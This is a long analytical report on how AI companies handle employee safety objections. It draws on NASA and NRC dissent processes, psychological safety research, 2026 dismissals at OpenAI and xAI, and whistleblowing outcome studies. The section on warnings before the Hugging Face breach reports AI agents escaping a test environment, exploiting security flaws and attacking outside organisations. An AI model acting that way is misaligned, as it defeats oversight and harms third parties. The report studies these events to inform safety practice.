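A 2006 shuttle launch at NASA shows what open dissent can look like. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* because foam could still break off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and the reasons for them before deciding to launch. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely, though one safe flight can't show that Griffin was right.

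There is little evidence on how well the process works in general. In a comparison that Harrison used, NASA measured the process's performance only through questions in its safety culture surveys.

### Can a company raise psychological safety?

Rocha's unsent email shows why rules alone may not be enough. The team's psychological safety, meaning its members' confidence that they can safely speak up, may also affect whether anyone uses the rules.

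Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), the best-known study, surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company, asking members whether they agreed with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." In teams with higher psychological safety, people were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback. Teams that did more of this also got better performance ratings from people outside the team. This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because people feel safer on a team that is doing well.

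Many later studies have found the same pattern. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples totaling more than 22,000 people, and linked psychological safety to information sharing, learning and performance. An earlier one, by Bret Sanner and Stuart Bunderson (2015), found that the links with learning and performance were stronger in work that depends heavily on knowledge, which would include most AI research. But combining correlational studies can't show what causes what.

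Experiments are rarer. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (2022), by Silvia Castro, Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe, describes a randomised trial with more than 1,000 teams at a healthcare company. Psychological safety rose when managers were encouraged to hold regular one-to-one meetings focused on each employee's needs. Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) randomly assigned some leaders to tell their teams about criticism they had received themselves, and others to ask their teams for feedback. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety, but asking for feedback had no lasting effect.

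Both trials had more encouraging results than the trials of speaking-up workshops for medical staff, perhaps because they changed what managers did. Their methods are also easy to copy. For example, Joanna could tell her team about a launch she had misjudged. However, both trials measured how safe people said they felt, so they can't show whether anyone would object to a launch that the whole company wanted.

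### What carries over to an AI company

AI companies release new models or major updates every few weeks, so even the NRC's new targets may be too slow. The tester who objected to the skipped biological weapons test had nine days, at most seven of them working days. The two trial cases at the NRC took slightly longer than that on average. The non-concurrence process is still the better of the two models, because it deals with an objection before the decision is final.

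A company could decide how long an objection should delay a launch based on whether it can undo the release. If the model runs only on the company's own servers and a few hundred customers have access, the chair can reasonably launch with the objection on record and a date for reviewing it. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the launch should wait until someone has answered the objection, because the company can't take the weights back. An internal model with access to the company's own systems may need the same caution.

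Unsettled risk standards are a harder problem. An NRC panel can compare a decision with regulations and decades of engineering practice, but a panel at an AI company may have to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as how much there is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that none scored above 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The frameworks also often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an employee might not know whom to persuade.

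This makes written launch criteria both harder to agree on and more valuable. A team that can't agree on an acceptable chance of catastrophe can still agree to run a particular test, have two biologists grade the answers and pause if more than a certain number are useful to an attacker. The number will be somewhat arbitrary, but it is better to argue about it well before a launch than the day before.

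AI companies have documented parts of this approach:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, says the company will document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information.
- OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists gaps in launch processes as an example of a safety concern, so an employee could use it to report that a team has no launch criteria.
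- In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with reviews by an internal team and by METR, the outside evaluator. Readers could see where the reviewers differed from the report's authors.

The Anthropic reviews come closest to a public record of dissent, but the company chose the reviewers, and an ordinary employee with an objection had no comparable place to publish it. Under OpenAI's policy, decisions should follow real debate, but the policy doesn't promise a record of the objections and replies. Without one, an employee who wasn't in the room can hardly judge whether that debate happened. The EU's code of practice suggests letting staff challenge decisions, but a company could do that in a meeting that leaves no record.

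Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written down, so some may do more in practice. Their results suggest that companies could improve quickly. The median score for risk governance, which includes who decides and who checks, was 20%, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%.

### Ritual dissent and ignored dissent

A team that has to record dissent may start producing it for show. Someone raises a mild objection at each review, the chair gives a standard answer, and both go into the log. Assigning a person to argue the other side has a similar weakness. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than someone playing the part. So a team should require people to answer objections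 but never to raise them, and it shouldn't set targets for the number raised. Harrison notes that the number of filings at the NRC could rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and the same would be true of the number of objections in a log.

Managers can also record dissent and then ignore it. The NRC leaders whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that they would keep the two processes even if neither ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal way to be heard. That is a decent reason to keep them, but an engineer who has spent weeks preparing a case will want more than a hearing. An AI company that took the same view could end up recording every objection without changing any launch decision.

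Managers find it somewhat harder to ignore objections when they have to give written reasons. At the US Food and Drug Administration, according to the same comparison, a manager who goes against the recommendation on a differing opinion must write a memo explaining why. The agency's survey results also improved after it made differing opinions more visible to staff. An AI company could do both, and could review its log of past objections every few months. If the chair rejected 30 objections and 9 of the feared problems then happened, the company has learned something about the chair's judgement. If none happened, the people objecting may need to adjust their own judgement, although a rare catastrophe might not show up in 30 cases.

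Someone other than the chair should do the checking. Internal audit is one candidate, but Schuett warns that it adds friction and that senior management can capture it. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal audit.

Company lawyers may reasonably object that a log creates evidence against the company. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC for non-concurrences in a letter with questions about the agency's rewriting of safety rules. A court or regulator could ask an AI company for similar records, and people who expect this may write less frankly. But the log could also help the company by showing that it considered a risk and had reasons for its decision. If the log left out dissent, the evaluator's emails to Joanna would still exist as evidence, but there would be no record of the chair's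 reply.

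## What has happened when AI company employees raised concerns?

Joanna and the evaluator are invented, but in 2026 two OpenAI employees did warn that the company was testing new models without enough monitoring. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI. In most of them, the people who spoke up later lost their jobs, and they and the company usually disagree about why.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

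The two employees emailed top executives some months before July 2026 to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also attacked other organisations.

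The New York Times published this account on 29 September, and Business Standard and The Straits Times were among the papers that carried it. The reporters had seen the messages, so there is little doubt about what the employees wrote. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards has weaker support because it comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously. The Times didn't report any retaliation against them.

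According to Yang's (2026) Chinese-language summary of the Times report for the site DoNews, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for reporting, and has slowed some of its AI development, but needs to improve faster. In this summary, the spokesperson doesn't say what the executives did about the two emails.

A formal report might not have changed the decision. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance checks that the right people are deciding with enough information, and executives who had read the emails arguably had enough. The employees lacked a way to reopen the question when new evidence arrived. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test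 environments. If someone had recorded the executives' answer and what would change it, those signs could have gone straight back to the executives.

Better monitoring might well have helped. On 29 October, OpenAI said that in a replay of the incident, its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But an attack is easier to catch when the monitor's designers already know about it, and the figure doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have had to check.

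On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses. OpenAI replied on 31 August. On 2 September, Casar called that reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

Twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote again on 29 October. They complained that OpenAI's August reply hadn't mentioned the two employees' warnings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI may have left them out deliberately, or whoever drafted the reply may not have known about them. A drafter could easily miss rejected concerns that exist only in executives' inboxes.

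The lawmakers said OpenAI had by then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They asked the company to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three had argued inside the company for keeping models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot dangerous behaviour. Balesni was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to this. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. The dispute over the dismissals isn't about one particular complaint to a manager.

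They had also spoken publicly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes their posts on X from the weeks before. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of what led to the dismissals. In September, a news article described a new OpenAI model, Astra, as having a design that made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their Signal chats. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety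 group Redwood Research.

The security staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) adds that, according to the Journal, OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved tool but said its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI had some reason to be nervous about leaks. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

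#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said on 1 October that its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a second statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI called the investigation "thorough" and the policies "clear". Chan reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

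According to Huo, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader also expressed strong agreement with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI's public statements didn't describe the information or what the researchers had done with it.

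#### The researchers' account

The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and published the letter on 8 October. They denied being the source of the article about Astra and said that it had undermined their own work. They also denied going outside the mandates of their jobs. In the letter and in posts on X, each gave a different account of the company's reasons:

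- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. It gave no details, he wrote, and "nothing was put in writing".
- Balesni wrote that on his exit call he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and worked with board members and senior executives.
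- Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and later asked IT to remove her access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also mentioned rumours at OpenAI about a board-level memo. They wrote that the company had never raised this with them, so they couldn't respond. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

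#### What the public evidence supports

Neither side has proved its case in public. OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the information publicly, since doing so could reveal it. But it could tell each researcher privately which message broke which rule, and by Korbak's account it hadn't. If he's right, that makes the company's reason harder to check, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, because California generally doesn't require employers to give written reasons for a dismissal.

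Because the messages in the chats with Greenblatt disappeared, the researchers have lost the best way to support any claim that the chats were harmless, and OpenAI may be unable to use the chats to prove that they contained confidential designs.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The timing is awkward, because Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. But a company can give evaluators wide access without letting each employee decide what to send them, and Koch, as AIWI's founder, isn't a neutral observer. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI asked staff to work closely with outsiders while, according to the article, it was still writing the rules for doing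 so.

Even if the researchers broke a rule, they could have a retaliation claim if they can identify a protected disclosure that contributed to the dismissals. Their chats with Greenblatt, an outside researcher, probably don't qualify, because he was neither a manager nor a government official. Their arguments inside OpenAI might qualify if the researchers warned a manager about a specific catastrophic danger or a broken law.

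In the letter of 29 October, the House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. A letter from individual members can't force a company to answer, though a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

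### A lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) is Reuters' account of the lawsuit. Everything in the article about Kim's treatment is an allegation.

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and says he was promoted to a leadership position within months. He says he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot, Grok. By his account, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim says Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

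xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Reuters doesn't say whether Kim made his complaints in writing. If he did, the lawsuit could bring those messages into public view. A draft of the presentation, with its date, could also help to show what he was about to tell the company's leaders.

Kim claims he warned xAI that its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". The wording matters because SB 53 wasn't in force when he lost his job, and section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers only reports of suspected violations. xAI could reply that Kim predicted violations but didn't report any. His case would be stronger if he had pointed to something Grok had already done and named the law it broke.

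If Kim's account is accurate, he might have done better to take the matter above Ba earlier, since he believed Musk agreed with him. But the planned presentation looks like an attempt to do that.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica. She had also raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. The public accounts don't make clear whom she told or whether she put her objections in writing.

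OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and that it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting published by KFGO, an American radio station.

We can't tell from the public evidence who is right. The timing fits retaliation, but people who raise concerns can also commit misconduct, and a company has to investigate a discrimination complaint whoever it is about. The most useful facts would be whether the male employee complained before she raised her objections, which would help the company's case, whether the investigator reported to someone whose launch she was opposing, which would help hers, and how OpenAI had punished similar conduct before.

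Her legal protection may depend on how she described the risk. Erotica on a chatbot falls well outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But if she had told a manager that the product would probably break a law on sexual material involving children, section 1102.5 might apply. A dismissal within weeks would also meet the 90-day limit for California's presumption of retaliation, which can apply in such cases.

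Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to the remaining staff. They are right about the effect, because colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess, and the cautious guess is that objecting to a launch is dangerous. Even an employer that acted properly has this problem, because it usually can't publish a personnel file to reassure staff.

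### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

The disputes of 2026 resemble an earlier one at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the company's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After what he described as a major security incident, he also sent it to board members.

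According to Aschenbrenner, whose account Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI then reprimanded him for going to the board, searched for a reason to dismiss him, and finally told him that it wouldn't have dismissed him without the memo. If OpenAI did tell him that, it is the most direct evidence of retaliation in any of these cases. But it rests on Aschenbrenner's own account of a conversation, and Mowshowitz says that his conclusions depend on that account being true and complete.

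OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. He says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In July 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". The company also disputed his description of the security incident, which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

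Internal politics, the memo and the shared document could all have contributed to Aschenbrenner's firing. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation.

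Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded him for reporting concerns to board members. OpenAI now says that staff can do this, so an employee who did it today could at least cite that statement.

In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI said it had removed safety researchers because they had shared information with outsiders. The company may be using its information rules to remove critics, or people who are very worried about AI may be more likely to seek outside advice and sometimes break a real rule in doing so. Either way, employees are safer if they get written permission before consulting an outsider.

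### Concerns that led to a change

The best public example of a company learning from a concern involves a flawed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. It made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and it could also reinforce their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

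On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had noticed a change in tone, but the company had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update because its other test results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The testers had a real concern but no number to put beside the favourable ones. OpenAI responded by changing how it approves launches. It said that it would:

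- explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the user trials looked good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add tests for flattery;
- let some users volunteer to try updates early.

The second change is the most valuable because it lets a tester object before having solid data. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how often the company has used the rule. The executives' answer about monitoring in 2026 suggests that a launch date could still outweigh a warning, though that warning was about security during tests, not how a model behaved towards users.

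In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. By October, Altman had promised wider access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI had reportedly paused work on its most capable models. The letter may have contributed to these decisions, but OpenAI was also under pressure from Congress and the press.

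OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 in 2026 because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Somebody must have reported those problems, presumably during routine testing. If so, normal channels worked, and the people who spoke up remain unknown because there was no dispute to report.

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October offer some similar evidence. They wrote that until that week staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They had little reason to flatter the company, although praising its past culture made the dismissals look like a sharper break from it.

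### Why public cases over-represent failures

A concern normally becomes public only if someone is unhappy enough to talk to a journalist, publish a letter or sue. A tester whose manager agrees to run another test has no reason to do so, and confidentiality rules would probably forbid it. Journalists also have little interest in a four-day launch delay.

Public cases can overstate how often companies mishandle concerns, because failures may be more likely than successes to become public. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that employees at AI companies raise 1,000 concerns in a year and the companies handle 950 of them well. If one in ten of the 50 failures becomes public, but only one in a thousand of the successes does, people will hear about five failures and roughly one success. Failures would make up about 83% of the public cases, though only 5% of all cases.

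The public record also misses many failures. Some people may stay quiet because they fear losing their shares or have signed a settlement, and others leave without speaking publicly. So the share of concerns that end badly is probably lower than public cases suggest, but the total number is probably higher.

Some failures take a long time to become public. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed publicly reported whistleblowing and retaliation incidents at each major AI company. The only entry for xAI was a leak about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. The list didn't include Kim's case. Kim says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, but he didn't sue until June 2026.

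The Institute also found no new public incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic since its previous edition that summer, and none at all at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Employees of the two Chinese companies may still have had concerns that didn't get a good answer. They may face greater risks if they speak publicly, and Western journalists have fewer contacts there.

For the same reason, the number of cases at OpenAI doesn't prove that it treats its staff worse than its competitors do. It may, but it also gets more press attention than most competitors and has many former employees who are willing to criticise it. A fair comparison would require knowing how many concerns employees raised at each company and what happened to each concern.

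The individual cases can't show how often warnings fail to change a decision, but they are still useful as evidence of what can go wrong. In the emails about monitoring, a clear written warning reached the right executives, but the schedule didn't change.

### The cases side by side

Italics mark allegations that the employer disputes or hasn't publicly confirmed.

| Concern | Raised with whom, and how | Known record | Company's account | How it ended |
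|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring of new models in tests, OpenAI, 2026 | Top executives, by email | Emails that New York Times reporters saw | It takes every safety report seriously | *No new safeguards*; Hugging Face breach in July; questions from Congress |
| Loss of monitorability, OpenAI, 2026 | Colleagues, executives and board members, in the course of work; also public posts | The researchers' letter and posts; some Signal chats had disappearing messages | The three mishandled sensitive information, and safety concerns weren't the reason | Dismissal on 1 October; *the stated reasons were a pretext*; questions from Congress |
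| Neglect of safety in Grok, xAI, by September 2025 | *Supervisor, in repeated complaints*; form unclear | Kim's court complaint | No immediate comment | Lawsuit in June 2026; *dismissal for raising concerns* |
| "Adult mode" and child safety, OpenAI, by January 2026 | Recipient and form unclear | Press reports | Dismissal for sexual discrimination, unrelated to her concerns | Dismissal in January 2026; she denies discriminating |
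| Weak security against foreign spies, OpenAI, 2023 | Colleagues and leaders, then board members, by memo | Aschenbrenner's account | Dismissal for leaking, not for his concerns | Dismissal in April 2024; *the memo was a deciding reason* |
| GPT-4o's behaviour felt "off", OpenAI, April 2025 | The company, as feedback from testing | OpenAI's published account | Launching was the wrong call | Withdrawal of the update began within three days; new launch rules |

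## Does preparation change how concerns are resolved?

The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring in 2026 did much of what a careful adviser would recommend. They sent a written warning to people with the authority to act, months before the breach, but the schedule didn't change. So preparation can't guarantee a good result. It is harder to tell whether it improves the odds, because researchers have mostly studied reports of misconduct in hospitals, public agencies and large companies, and have rarely compared people who prepared with similar people who didn't.

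### Four meanings of "resolved"

A concern could count as resolved when:

- the company has fixed the risk;
- whoever made the decision knew the relevant facts;
- the person who raised the concern came to no harm;
- that person accepted the outcome, perhaps while still disagreeing with it.

Suppose the chair of the launch review knows about the evaluator's 360 unmonitored runs and launches anyway, a week before the scores are due. The chair made an informed decision, but the risk remains. The evaluator might accept the decision and keep working as before, or might lose the next project and leave. A study that counted only whether risks were fixed would record both outcomes as failures.

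These measures can give very different results. The British study *Whistleblowing*, by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, covers 1,000 cases from the charity's advice line, the same ones that Vandekerckhove and Phillips used. The wrongdoing had stopped in 21 (54%) of the 39 cases where the charity knew how it ended. In the 62 cases where the charity knew what happened to the caller, 53 callers (85%) were still struggling, for example because they had lost their job or heard nothing back. Both percentages probably make outcomes look worse than they were, because people rarely call an advice line again to report that things went well.

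None of the outcome studies measures whether the decision-maker had the full facts, which may be the fairest test for a disputed safety judgement.

### Companies with busy hotlines

The largest study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), compares companies rather than employees. It uses data from the hotline vendor NAVEX on nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were lower.

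The differences were modest. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier draft that covered more than 900 companies. An increase in hotline use of one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year, or about two fewer for a company with 50, and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%.

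Heavy hotline use may be a sign that a company is well run rather than the reason it is. At a company whose managers usually answer concerns well, staff might expect a good answer from the hotline too, and so use it often. The company might also face few lawsuits because its managers settle most problems in person. If the hotline broke down for a year, the number of lawsuits might hardly change. Stubben and Welch controlled for measurable differences between companies, but no database records how well managers listen. They also found that the companies that used their hotlines most tended to be older and more profitable, and that companies with weaker governance used theirs less.

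Another possible bias works in the opposite direction. Companies with more misconduct should get both more reports and more lawsuits, which would make hotlines look harmful. The study instead found fewer lawsuits at companies with more reports, so either the hotlines or the kind of management that goes with them probably does some good. The result should also somewhat reassure managers who worry that a hotline creates evidence for people who sue. If that were its main effect, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits.

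These results provide little direct evidence about AI safety. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. The researchers couldn't read what people had written. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of how risky a launch was, since a company can take a serious risk, be lucky and never be sued. For an AI company's board, the most useful lesson is probably that a rise in reports after the company advertises its hotline doesn't mean conduct is getting worse.

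### Staff who followed the procedure

In 2014, a government-commissioned review of whistleblowing in England's National Health Service (NHS) surveyed staff. *Does Following A Whistleblowing Procedure Make A Difference?* (Lewis and Vandekerckhove, 2015) reports answers from 15,120 staff of NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and 4,644 staff in primary care, such as doctors' surgeries and pharmacies. About 35% of the trust staff had raised a concern about wrongdoing, and 36.5% of those had used their employer's whistleblowing procedure. Among primary care staff, about 22% had raised a concern, 47.5% of whom had used the procedure.

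Staff who had used the procedure were more likely to say that someone had investigated their concern and that they had received praise for raising it, and more likely to be satisfied with the response. People who didn't know whether their employer had a procedure were the most likely to feel unsafe after speaking up. Lewis and Vandekerckhove conclude that following a procedure "leads to better outcomes", and they cite a Norwegian study with a similar conclusion.

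The survey does not establish that using a procedure changes how concerns are resolved. Each trust's chief executive decided how to publicise the survey, and staff chose whether to answer, so nobody knows how typical the respondents were. People who distrust a procedure also tend to avoid it, and a third of the trust staff who had bypassed theirs said they had a reason for doing so. Those who used the procedure may therefore have worked in places where speaking up was already safer. They had also taken advice more often, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the advice from that of the procedure. Lewis and Vandekerckhove give the direction of most of the differences they report, but not the size.

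Even with procedures widely available, only 43% of the trust staff who had raised a concern said that anyone had investigated it, and 39.5% were satisfied with the organisation's internal response. About 38% took the matter further internally, but only 17.7% of those who did said this had resolved it. Harder cases are more likely to need escalation, so the low figure doesn't show that escalating was a mistake.

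### Support from managers

*Whistling While They Work* is a series of Australian studies of how organisations treat people who report wrongdoing. The second study, which also covered New Zealand, was the first large project to examine how managers handle whistleblowing in both business and government. Its main results are in *Clean as a whistle* (2019). According to Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions*, the study drew on the experiences of 17,778 people in 46 organisations. Of the whistleblowers, 81.6% had faced negative repercussions, and 42% had been treated unfairly. The larger figure presumably includes consequences such as stress, which can happen without anyone meaning to punish the person.

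A survey of whole workforces has an advantage over advice-line records because people who had good experiences can answer it too. But it can miss people who have already lost their jobs, and organisations that let researchers survey their staff may be better run than most.

*Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, a newsletter article from IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the Australian state of Victoria, reports that research by A. J. Brown, the project's leader, highlighted the importance of an organisation's culture and of risk assessments. When a concern arrives, a manager could do a simple risk assessment by asking who might want to punish the person who raised it and how to prevent that. Joanna could have asked herself on 7 April who would lose a bonus if the launch slipped. But an organisation that does these assessments probably treats its staff well in other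 ways too, so the research can't show how much the assessments themselves help.

Laws and policies don't seem to be enough to protect whistleblowers. IBAC also reports that the share of public-sector whistleblowers who suffered mistreatment had changed little in the decade since the first study. Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection, new research shows* (2021) describes a later analysis of more than 1,300 cases in 33 organisations, 29 of them in the public sector. More than half of the public-interest whistleblowers who suffered serious repercussions received no remedy. This should make employees cautious about relying on a legal right to repair the damage afterwards. But the findings don't show whether people who knew their rights beforehand did better.

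### How common is retaliation?

The share of people who report being victimised for raising a concern depends heavily on whom researchers ask. In *Impact report 2024* (2025) from Protect, the British charity formerly called Public Concern at Work, 68% of callers to its advice line said they had faced victimisation or felt forced to resign. Forty per cent said their employer had ignored the concern, and 1% said anyone had thanked them. In Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026), 71% of callers reported victimisation, bullying or pressure to resign. In the NHS surveys, however, only about 17% of staff who had raised a concern said that management had victimised them.

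The charity asked about a wider range of harm, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people ring an advice line when they are in trouble. Neither figure measures the risk an AI researcher takes by raising a concern in a launch review. Most such concerns are milder than the ones that reach an advice line, and raising many of them is part of the researcher's job.

A percentage can also mislead readers who overlook which group it describes. In the study of 1,000 advice-line cases, 297 people described an actual response from management to their first attempt to raise a concern, and employers had dismissed 71 of them (24%). But those 71 were only about 8% of the 868 callers who had raised a concern. The true share may be somewhat higher, since some callers may not have mentioned a dismissal or may have lost their job after the call.

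The same study is somewhat encouraging for people who persist. After a first attempt, 74% of the callers whose notes covered the point said the organisation had done nothing about the wrongdoing, and 20% said there was an investigation. After a third attempt, 44% said nothing had been done and 52% said there was an investigation. Dismissals also rose, from about 8% of callers who had made a first attempt to 13% of those who had made a third. These figures don't show that repeating a concern causes investigations or dismissals. People with strong evidence may be more willing to try three times, and those whose employer fixed the problem early had no reason to try again. Only 71 callers provided information about the wrongdoing after a third attempt.

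### Advice before speaking up

The nearest thing to a test of early preparation is Public Concern at Work's *Whistleblowing* (2016), a notice about a review of the charity's previous five years. The charity called early advice the most effective step a whistleblower can take. It said that positive outcomes "doubled" for people who sought advice early, but that 70% of workers sought it only after speaking up.

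Chambers' *Public Concern at Work publishes whistleblowing review*, a summary on a legal directory's website, reports that positive outcomes in the same review increased by 26% when people rang before raising the concern, which is far short of a doubling. A positive outcome meant that the employer handled the concern well and the person suffered no consequences. The two claims could agree if positive outcomes rose by 26 percentage points, from 26% to 52%. But because 70% of callers rang after raising the concern, about 34% of all callers would then have had a positive outcome, and the review found that 80% had a bad one. The charity may have calculated the figures from different groups of callers.

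Whichever figure is right, the comparison is biased towards early callers. Suppose 100 people speak up without advice and it goes well for 60 of them. Those 60 have no reason to ring. If 30 of the other 40 ring, the charity will see 30 late callers with bad outcomes and none with good ones, even though speaking up without advice went well for most people. Early callers, by contrast, include people whose concerns would have gone smoothly anyway. A fair test would require following people from before they spoke up, with and without advice, which the charity's records don't allow.

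Early advice may still help. An adviser can warn someone not to copy files, or suggest naming the rule that the company may have broken. But the evidence doesn't justify telling someone at an AI company that calling a lawyer will double their chances of a good outcome.

### Records, informal talks and legal knowledge

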